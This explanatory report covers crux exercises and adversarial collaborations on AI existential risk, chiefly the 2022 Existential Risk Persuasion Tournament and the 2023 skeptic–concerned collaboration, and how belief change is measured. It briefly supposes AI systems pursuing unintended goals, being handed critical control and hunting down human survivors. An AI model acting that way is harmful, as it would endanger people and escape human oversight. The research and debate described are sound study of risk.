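# Evidence on whether structured crux exercises changed beliefs about AI risk

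## What a crux exercise is and how a change of belief is measured

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They usually worry that systems far more capable than people will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Other people who know the same arguments think the chance is negligible. Some informed people have put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at about one in a thousand, and others at one in five or higher.

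A crux exercise is an organised effort to get people who disagree to find, state or test the claims their disagreement depends on. Since about 2021, researchers and forecasters have run a number of these exercises on AI risk, including a forecasting tournament, a two-month collaboration between opposed groups, written and recorded conversations between researchers, models that link claims together, and public debates and prizes. The organisers mostly hoped that participants, or an audience, would change their minds once they saw the real point of dispute. Finding out whether anyone did requires a definition of a change of mind about a probability, because the phrase can mean several quite different things.

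### Cruxes and double cruxes

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion, or the probability they give that conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether middle-school students should wear uniforms. The supporter believes that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes, and she would drop her support if she learned that they don't. That belief is her crux. If her opponent would support uniforms on learning that they do have this effect, the claim is a double crux, meaning a crux for both of them.

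The same name also refers to the conversation method for finding such a claim. The two people first agree on what their words mean, using test cases and numbers where they can. Each lists their own cruxes alone, to avoid anchoring on the other's, and then they compare lists. When they find an overlap, they imagine the claim settled each way and check whether their views would change. If the shared claim is too vague to test, they repeat the process one level down until they reach something they can research. CFAR counts finding the claim as progress because the two people now agree on what their disagreement depends on and can look at the evidence together.

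An example shows when this hope is sound. Suppose both people agree that uniforms are 90% likely to be a good policy if they blunt class distinctions, and 10% likely if they do not. She thinks there is a 90% chance that they do, and he thinks there is a 10% chance. Her probability that uniforms are a good policy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and his is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If a study settled whether uniforms blunt class distinctions, both would move to 90% or both to 10%, and they would no longer disagree.

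Suppose instead that he thinks uniforms would be only 40% likely to be a good policy even if they did blunt class distinctions. He then starts at 13%, and a study finding that uniforms do blunt class distinctions leaves her at 90% and him at 40%. The claim was a crux for both in the sense that both moved, but they are still 50 points apart. Most beliefs about large questions rest on several considerations, so we should expect disagreements about AI to follow this pattern.

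Aumann's agreement theorem also gives a theoretical reason for the optimism. Duncan Sabien lists it among the ideas behind the method in *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's participant handbook. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree about a probability if they start from identical prior probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's current ones (each knows them, knows that the other knows, and so on). Scholars have questioned how far this applies to practical disputes, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* particularly questions the assumption of identical priors. People do not meet that assumption if they come to a discussion of AI with different expectations about how fast the world usually changes.

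The method also depends on people naming their real cruxes. Pablo, who created the entry on cruxes at the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, contrasts a crux with an objection that is not the critic's "true rejection", meaning that the critic would still reject the view if the objection were fully answered. The phrase goes back to a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. If an exercise collects objections of this sort, participants can have every one answered without changing their beliefs.

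### Adversarial collaboration

The other source of these exercises is adversarial collaboration, a method from experimental psychology in which people with opposing views work together under agreed rules to find or test what divides them. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Daniel Kahneman traced his interest in the method to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree in advance that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her view after all. When she tested his theory in the same way, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of an unwelcome result. Amending a theory slightly to fit a known result is much easier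 than reasoning forward from the theory to a result it does not predict.

Kahneman later wrote a protocol, and a revised version was published after a harder case, a joint project with Ralph Hertwig, a critic of his work, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the project. Under its protocol, the two sides look for results that would change their minds, "at least to some extent", and say beforehand how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter writes these statements down to prevent later disputes about what was said. Both sides accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more.

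The dispute concerned a well-known error. People who read a description of Linda, a former student activist, tend to judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig held that the error would vanish if researchers asked about frequencies ("of 100 people like Linda, how many are…?") in unambiguous wording. In the first experiment the error persisted, even with a phrase that both men had expected to remove it. Hertwig suspected that the unrelated filler item in the questionnaire was the cause. The second experiment dropped it, and the error disappeared with his wordings. Kahneman asked for several fillers and a ranking task, and in the third experiment the error came back. Mellers and colleagues wrote that they disagreed at the end as they had at the start. They still thought the project a success because it had produced surprising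 results and new testable hypotheses.

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in 2023, it used questions that would be answered soon. It asked two opposed camps for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. It then scored each question by how far the answer should move those forecasts.

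### What a study has to record

Measuring a change of belief requires at least one forecast from each person before the exercise and another from the same person after it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a talk at Harvard in which Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human survival. They received 129 answers before the event and 113 after it, but based their main analysis on the 89 people who answered both times. If they had compared all the early answers with all the late ones, people who left early or arrived late could have shifted the average without anyone changing their mind.

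The wording of the question must also stay the same. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. A reasonable answer is 1/6 if you are asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if you are asked whether one could. The answers differ by a factor of four although your beliefs haven't changed. Similar differences in wording are common in questions about AI catastrophe. Extinction is narrower than "extinction or severe disempowerment", and a catastrophe "by 2100" is narrower than one at any time. Kestin and Soares asked respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and they give that assumption as one reason their figures don't match those of an earlier survey of AI researchers.

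Even well-measured forecasts from before and after an exercise don't show what caused a change, so a study should also ask participants why their forecasts changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. That May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Participants read the news, and many whose forecasts changed did not credit the arguments made in the project. These explanations are useful but not decisive. Kahneman thought people believe the reasons because they already believe the conclusion. If he was right, participants may sincerely give reasons they came up with only after changing their minds. Cruxes written down in advance are better evidence because researchers can check whether a participant's forecast changed when their belief about the crux did.

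A study also needs a comparison group of similar people who answer the same questions on the same dates but do not take part in the exercise. Without one, it cannot separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of news or from the random variation in people's answers when asked the same question twice. This variation causes the most trouble when organisers pick people for extreme views, as they nearly always do for exercises on disagreement. Some of those people will have given an answer that was unusually extreme for them on the day of selection, and their next answer will tend to be closer to the middle with or without the exercise.

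Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. They also warn that people who have just heard a talk on the danger of AI may feel some pressure to report a higher figure, which anonymous polling reduces but cannot remove. A second poll some weeks later would help, but few exercises of any kind include one.

### Four outcomes

A crux exercise can have at least four outcomes, and any of them can occur without the others. Reports on these exercises often use "updating" and "convergence" as though they were one thing.

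An individual update is a change in the probability that one person gives to a claim. A shift in the group's median is a change in the middle answer when all the answers are in order of size. Suppose five people put the risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and then, in the same order, revise their answers to 4%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 20%. Four of the five have updated, two of them by a lot, but the median is still 10%. The median can also move when most people don't update. At the Harvard talk it rose by one answer band, although 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times.

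The gap between two people or groups is a separate measure. It can shrink, which is convergence, or grow, which is polarization. If everyone in a group with a median of 5% and a group with a median of 20% adds five percentage points after hearing alarming news, both medians rise but the gap stays at 15 points. The gap can also close because only one side moved, so a report of convergence should identify who moved.

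Finally, people can come to understand a dispute better without changing their beliefs. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could summarise each other's arguments well. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations and found that deeper understanding was the most common outcome. Bystanders can benefit too. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast for their use, and does not try to reconcile the speakers. Better understanding is a real benefit, but forecasts cannot detect it, so a study has to test for it, for example by asking each side to state the other's case and having the other side mark the result.

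### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether two people's estimates have converged can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. For example, if one person goes from 2% to 1% and another from 40% to 30%, the difference between them shrinks from 38 to 29 percentage points. But the ratio grows from 20 to 30, because the first person halved their estimate while the second cut theirs by a quarter.

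Log-odds capture this second way of looking. For a probability p,

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where ln is the natural logarithm and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The gap between two people is the difference between their log-odds, or equivalently the logarithm of the ratio of their odds:

before: ln( (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.02 / 0.98) ) = ln 32.7 ≈ 3.49

after: ln( (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.01 / 0.99) ) = ln 42.4 ≈ 3.75

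On this scale the two have polarized.

Percentage points are the better scale for decisions, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. A drop from 40% to 30% removes ten times as much expected harm as a drop from 2% to 1%. Log-odds are better for questions about evidence. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to a person's log-odds, equal to the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the two people who start at 2% and 40% learn something that both consider half as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first goes to about 1% and the second to 25%. The gap between them falls from 38 points to 24, which suggests that they now disagree much less. In log-odds the gap is unchanged, which is the better description, because they agreed about the evidence throughout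 and still disagree as much as before about everything else that bears on the question.

The choice between percentage points and log-odds matters most when one side's estimate is close to zero, as it usually is in disputes over AI catastrophe. In percentage points, a skeptic at 0.1% has almost no room to move down, and a fivefold increase in their estimate may go unnoticed. Answer bands also hide changes. Kestin and Soares offered seven, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and they point out that a move of one band can mean 5 points at the ends or 20 in the middle. Someone who went from 4% to 1% would have chosen the same band both times, though in log-odds that is a bigger move than from 50% to 70%. If a study records exact figures, readers can calculate the gap on both scales, and they should be wary of a claim of convergence that holds on only one.

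### When advanced AI arrives and how dangerous it is

One more confusion concerns what the forecast is about. Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, which people in the field call timelines, are not beliefs about how dangerous it will be. If a catastrophe of the relevant kind needs advanced AI to exist first, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given advanced AI by then)

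and two people can agree on the first factor and be worlds apart on the second. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did just that. Their median probabilities that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 were 90% and 88%, beside final risk estimates of 0.12% and 20%. If one treats each set of medians as a single person's beliefs, which is only roughly legitimate, the chance of catastrophe given such AI comes to about 0.13% for one camp and 23% for the other.

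A person who watches AI systems improve and moves their expected date for powerful AI from 2060 to 2035 has made a large update about timelines, but may not have changed their belief about risk, since both dates fall well before 2100. Beliefs about timelines and risk can still be related. Someone who thinks safety research needs decades will find an early arrival more dangerous than a late one, so a shorter timeline is a crux for them. Someone who expects powerful AI to be easy to control will not be much more worried by the same news. An exercise that records only expected dates cannot distinguish between these two people.

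## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came much closer to agreeing on when advanced AI would arrive than on how likely it was to cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It put 169 people with very different views into teams, offered money for good forecasts and explanations, and recorded their views before and after they argued.

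Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, planned the tournament with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent four decades studying how well people predict events. Karger described the project in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had recently published *The Precipice*, which includes a widely cited table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. Karger could find no systematic survey to compare with it. He and Tetlock wanted several hundred people to answer identical questions, but they knew that the usual kind of forecasting tournament suits this subject badly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) pointed out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find near-term events that can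 stand in for the long-run outcome.

### Who took part

About half the participants were superforecasters, generalists identified in Tetlock's earlier research for their accuracy on short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or general long-run risks. The organisers recruited the experts by writing to research groups, university departments and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts screened the applicants by publications and work history.

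*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the working paper on the tournament, lists 32 AI experts, 15 specialists in long-run risk, 12 experts each on biological and nuclear threats, and 9 on climate. That makes 80 experts, so the other 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, so someone seems to have swapped the two totals. A later version of the paper appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

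### The four stages

In the first stage everyone worked alone. Participants gave their forecasts, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's.

In the second stage, the organisers teamed superforecasters with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, whose field might be nuclear weapons or climate rather than AI. Team members discussed the questions on an online platform and then revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the groups, so that superforecasters and experts shared teams for the first time, and asked everyone to revise again. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own one last time.

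Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words. Teams also summarized their main arguments, including those that had not settled a dispute.

All participants had to answer the existential risk questions, which asked for the probability that each threat would cause a disaster by 2030, 2050 and 2100. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and "catastrophe" meant at least 10% of humanity dying within five years. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from a nuisance to human extinction. Each participant also received 45 randomly selected shorter-range questions, such as how much developers would spend on training the largest AI system.

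### What the organisers paid for

Some of these questions will be answered soon enough to reward participants for accurate forecasts. The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people maximise their expected payment by reporting the probability they really believe.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Participants gave their own probability, with no reward attached, and then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers without seeing them. They earned money for coming close. Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon resolve. People who predicted a superforecaster panel's answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were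 more accurate than people with no incentive.

The persuasion prizes worked differently again. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

None of these payments rewarded participants for changing their own forecasts for 2100. A superforecaster who understood why the AI experts were so worried, and correctly predicted their median, could collect the reward without revising their own forecast. The payments encouraged people to understand the other side, which is one possible outcome of a crux exercise, but any convergence depended on the arguments persuading them.

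### How far apart the groups were

In the tournament's final forecasts, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The table compares the final medians for AI with those for other threats. The expert medians for single threats include only specialists in that field, while those for all causes combined include every expert in the tournament. The figures come from Rodriguez and Harris, except the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe, which is from the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

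| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would give higher numbers for every risk. Their agreement with the superforecasters about natural extinction suggests otherwise. Scientists have some idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups could start from the same record. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the experts' median estimates for those were six to eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

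The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The 5,000-person threshold for extinction may explain much of this reversal. A nuclear war would probably leave people alive in deserts, on islands or in isolated tribes, whereas an AI system could in principle hunt down survivors. Several teams doubted it would, because people in remote places would pose no threat to it and finding them all would take a lot of resources. The organisers left climate change out of these questions because climate experts told them its effects would arrive too slowly to meet the five-year definition of a catastrophe.

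The two groups disagreed far less about when AI would advance than about how it would affect the world. The median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But AI experts put the chance of a year with more than 15% growth in the world economy before 2100 at 25%, and superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%.

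After the tournament, the organisers tested how much the risk forecasts depended on when advanced AI arrives. They asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour or something equally transformative, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The arrival date was therefore a crux for people in both groups, but agreeing on it would not have closed the gap between them. The experts' median would have gone from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, while the difference would have grown from under two percentage points to five. The two groups disagreed mostly about what happens once AGI exists.

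### How much the forecasts moved

In the first stage, before any discussion, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end of the tournament, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%.

In percentage points, the gap shrank from 5.5 to about 2.6, which is more than half. As a ratio it shrank from 12 to about 8. In log-odds:

first stage: ln( (0.06 / 0.94) / (0.005 / 0.995) ) ≈ 2.54

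end: ln( (0.03 / 0.97) / (0.0038 / 0.9962) ) ≈ 2.09

That is a reduction of less than a fifth. The gap narrowed on every scale, but only because the experts lowered their median by half. The superforecasters lowered theirs by about a quarter, which moved them further from the experts.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "persuasion was largely a wash". He puts little weight even on the narrowing of the AI forecasts. It is statistically significant (p < 0.05) only assuming that participants' forecasts are independent, and participants had spent months talking to one another in teams. News during the tournament might also have reassured the experts, for instance by showing that more people were working on AI safety. The forecasts for AI extinction by 2050 and for extinction from all causes also narrowed, but large gaps remained. The organisers had too few early answers to the 45 shorter-range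 questions to measure any movement.

Dropouts make the change harder to interpret. About half the experts (51%) left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who left had been more worried than those who stayed, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger called this a big problem for measuring changes of belief. He thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much anyway, so the final medians are still representative, but this is his impression and can't be checked without the missing forecasts.

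The tournament also had no comparison group, so even if every expert had stayed, the fall from 6% to 3% might partly reflect changes of mind that would have happened without the debate. In Karger's working paper, the organisers report "minimal convergence" and call it a puzzle that people with incentives to persuade one another did not move closer together after months of debate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds even among the most active participants.

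The answers also varied widely, which the medians don't show. One superforecaster initially put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, while the group's median for that date was one in a million. At every stage, the data include at least one superforecaster's answer of exactly zero, though this may be due to rounding. If anyone sincerely meant zero, no argument could have persuaded them, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

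Superforecasters and experts did both give AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk or assign 100 new researchers. Karger speculated to Rodriguez and Harris that the groups might also agree about policy. He said people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of ten might still all support a liability regime for AI systems, in which case it could be better to look for such agreement than to keep arguing about the probabilities.

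### What participants said about the debates

Participants had to divide their attention between AI and every other threat in the tournament. One superforecaster counted 59 questions in the persuasion stages. The organisers had asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to take on more. The superforecaster would have preferred to ignore most of the list and argue about two cruxes: when AGI would become dangerous if it did not pursue the goals its makers intended, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and he thought the discussion was mostly exhausted after a couple of weeks.

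His account includes a small example of a crux exercise working. Many superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like the hype before earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed. One man, however, had a specific reason for his doubt. He could not see how an AI system would ever understand cause and effect. The superforecaster pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causal reasoning, and the man came to think that the problem might be soluble. The man probably had similar doubts that they never discussed.

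Other participants described a wide range of effort. One said that only about a third of his team joined the discussion, and that one member held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered forecasters giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A third said that most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Karger, who read the exchanges during the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. In one kind of unproductive exchange, an expert would base a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion. In the better exchanges, somebody pointed out a fact that another person had overlooked, and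 that person changed their forecast.

Several participants blamed the format. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months, and the organisers did not require a minimum number of posts as they had in the first team stage. One participant thought comment threads were a poor place to untangle such complicated disagreements and kept wanting to set up calls. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger accepts much of this. The organisers did not put people in a room, set hours for discussion or have anyone guide two opponents to the point that divided them. If he did it again, he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

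Teams' written arguments show that participants at least stated opposing positions. The less worried participants expected progress to slow, perhaps because larger models would stop bringing large gains. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and people to refuse to give AI control of anything critical, and they stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. The more worried replied that AI had been improving quickly for a decade, that people would hand over control because it was efficient, and that developers might get only a few attempts at making a powerful system safe. Most of these claims are about how institutions will behave decades from now. The short-range questions did little to settle them, because the organisers found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts.

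### Was the exposure too shallow?

Some readers dismissed the lack of movement, saying that many participants were new to arguments about AI extinction. They thought that even a clever person would need more than a couple of months of part-time discussion, shared with many other subjects, to absorb a way of thinking that took its proponents years to develop. One participant with some knowledge of the field noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. However, he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the organisers say their experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories.

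Karger replies that this complaint applies to any study, since participants could always have spent longer, and that superforecasters and experts spent more time on this project than on any comparable one. The lack of movement among the most active participants also counts against the complaint, because they should have moved most if too little exposure were the obstacle. But the tournament covered dozens of questions, so somebody could have posted every day and still spent few hours on AI. The XPT is therefore good evidence about how broad, loosely organised debate affects forecasts of AI risk, but much weaker evidence about the effect of concentrated debate. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next project, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, to test concentrated debate among 22 people who argued only about AI.

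### Who counted as an expert

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and often regard AI as one of the gravest dangers. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Critics therefore say that the forecasts differed partly because the experts came from a community that worries about AI and the superforecasters did not, and that a random sample of AI researchers would have given lower estimates.

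The organisers do not claim that their experts represent any wider group. Karger called them a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing to do a four-month project. But their extinction forecasts roughly match those in earlier academic surveys. He also pointed out that the sample may be missing the most alarmed experts, because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters refused his invitation because they thought the risks were not real and the experts were wrong, so those who joined may worry more than superforecasters in general.

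This criticism mainly weakens the medians as estimates of the true risk or of what "experts" think. It matters less for whether argument changes minds, because testing that requires two groups who disagree, and the tournament had them. But it does affect how far the answer generalises. People who had already spent hundreds of hours on the subject, many of them among friends who shared their concern, had presumably heard most of the objections a superforecaster could raise. A panel of AI researchers with no settled opinion on extinction might have changed its views more.

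### Rewards for forecasts that nobody can check

A forecaster who gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 expected humanity to survive with 97% probability, and one who gave 0.38% expected it with 99.62% probability. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.03, so survival would be only very weak evidence for the second forecaster over the first. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to settle bets. Even a perfectly honest market in such forecasts could therefore do little to separate good ones from bad.

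Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait until 2100, but it rewards people for predicting opinions. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, and among the best fifth of superforecasters the median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.09%. This may not mean that the lower estimates are more accurate, because superforecasters did better than experts at this task only by predicting other superforecasters better, and they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The questions that have already resolved don't show which group to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 of them and found their overall accuracy about equal.

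Weak incentives do not fully explain the lack of convergence. Few participants can have thought that a small payment depended on whether they wrote 3% or 0.4%, so most presumably wrote what they believed. The rewards may have affected participants' effort more than their forecasts. Some said they lost motivation over the months, and one said he kept going partly because of the money.

### Anchoring and very small numbers

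The tournament's organisers also recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them about the same risks. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers then showed people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop, whereas four months of debate had changed the AI experts' estimate by a factor of two.

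Karger does not conclude that the lower figure is right. In a later version, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Most people have little practice in telling one in a thousand from one in a million. Karger cited Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said in an interview that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction and put the probability at about 15%.

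Some critics suspect that the tournament's participants were open to the same influence. Their background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median estimates were close to 5% at both the start and the end of the tournament. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought others had treated Ord's 10% as the most alarmed position available and had not wanted to seem more extreme. A member of the institute's staff replied that most of the experts had arrived with well-considered opinions and that superforecasters are used to handling probabilities, so both groups should be harder to sway than the public. That is plausible, but nobody had repeated the test on either group when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024.

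Anchoring could explain much of the level of the forecasts, but it is less useful for explaining why the groups stayed apart. Everyone received the same reading, and a shared anchor should pull people towards the same place. The superforecasters finished at 0.38%, about a thirteenth of the 5% that appeared so often on the list. Anchoring could produce the gap only if the experts were much more suggestible than the superforecasters, which the tournament did not test. The public survey does show that changing how people are asked for a very small probability can shift their answers far more than the debates did, so the movement from 0.5% to 0.38% may not reflect anything that anyone said.

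## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's next exercise was a debate among 22 people from 1 April to 31 May 2023, in which neither side moved far towards the other. The organisers ran it partly to answer the complaint that XPT participants had engaged too little with the arguments about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, which the institute released in March 2024.

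### Who took part

The organisers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. All the skeptics had taken part in the XPT and had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers picked skeptics who had explained their forecasts well and got on with others. Nine of them were superforecasters and the other two were experts from the tournament.

For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people who were likely to put the risk above 10% and could argue for that view clearly. They first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. Then they looked to places such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Several of the people they chose had good public records on short-range forecasts.

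Most participants had already made up their minds. The skeptics had been through months of debate in the XPT, and anyone it had persuaded would presumably not have qualified as a skeptic. Many of the concerned participants studied AI risk for a living. Like the XPT's results for experts, these results show how much argument changes the views of people who have already heard many of the arguments.

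Regression to the mean, which is expected when people are chosen for extreme views, is a smaller problem here than it looks, because everyone gave a new forecast at the start of the project. The organisers had chosen the skeptics on their 2022 forecasts and the concerned group on reputation. If a skeptic's 2022 forecast had been unusually low by chance, most of the correction would already have happened by the time of the new one. The opening forecasts did differ from what the organisers expected, with a high of 3% among the skeptics and a low of 4% in the concerned group.

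### What they were forecasting

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project dropped the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors and counted either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that began before 2100. In such a collapse, for at least a million years, either the world economy would produce less than $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars, roughly a hundredth of what it produced in 2022) or the human population would stay below one million.

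A catastrophe would count as caused by AI if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed it would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count as a catastrophe.

This test of causation is broad. Blake, one of the skeptics (all names are aliases), pointed out that it would cover a new virus that terrorists designed with AI, or a nuclear war that began because AI had changed the balance of power. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by the end of the century that it would play some part in almost any disaster short of an asteroid strike. A skeptic could therefore give a figure well above zero without believing that an AI system would ever turn against people.

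### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers asked for 3 to 10 hours a week and paid participants hourly for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Part of the difference came from extra material for the skeptics. Before the project they read *The Most Important Century*, essays by Open Philanthropy founder Holden Karnofsky, and other readings that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. If people disagreed because they hadn't seen the other side's case, the skeptics should have changed their views more than the concerned group did.

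Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each summarised the other's view, and then the two looked for cruxes. Staff moderated most of these calls, about 35 in all. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, which participants answered in roughly ten minutes each. They then developed four questions meant to take about an hour each. For each one, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Based on these answers, resolving even one of the best questions by 2030 should close only about 5% of the gap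 between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files contain each person's answers, under the aliases.

The forum threads were often good. In one, the skeptic Kim argued that AI systems as able as human researchers might not speed up AI research much. Books helped people print more books and trucks carried parts for more trucks, Kim wrote, but neither led to explosive growth. Kim also argued that a shortage of clever people can't be what holds research back, because AI companies could hire millions more and don't. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that good machine learning researchers are scarce and take years to train, whereas copies of an AI system would be cheap to run and companies could add them far faster than people can raise and educate children. Kim answered that Google had plenty of money to hire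 researchers and evidently thought the returns were too low. Dean, another skeptic, added that datacentres take a lot of time and resources to build. They answered each other's points but still disagreed about how cheap and useful AI researchers would be, which nobody could check in 2023.

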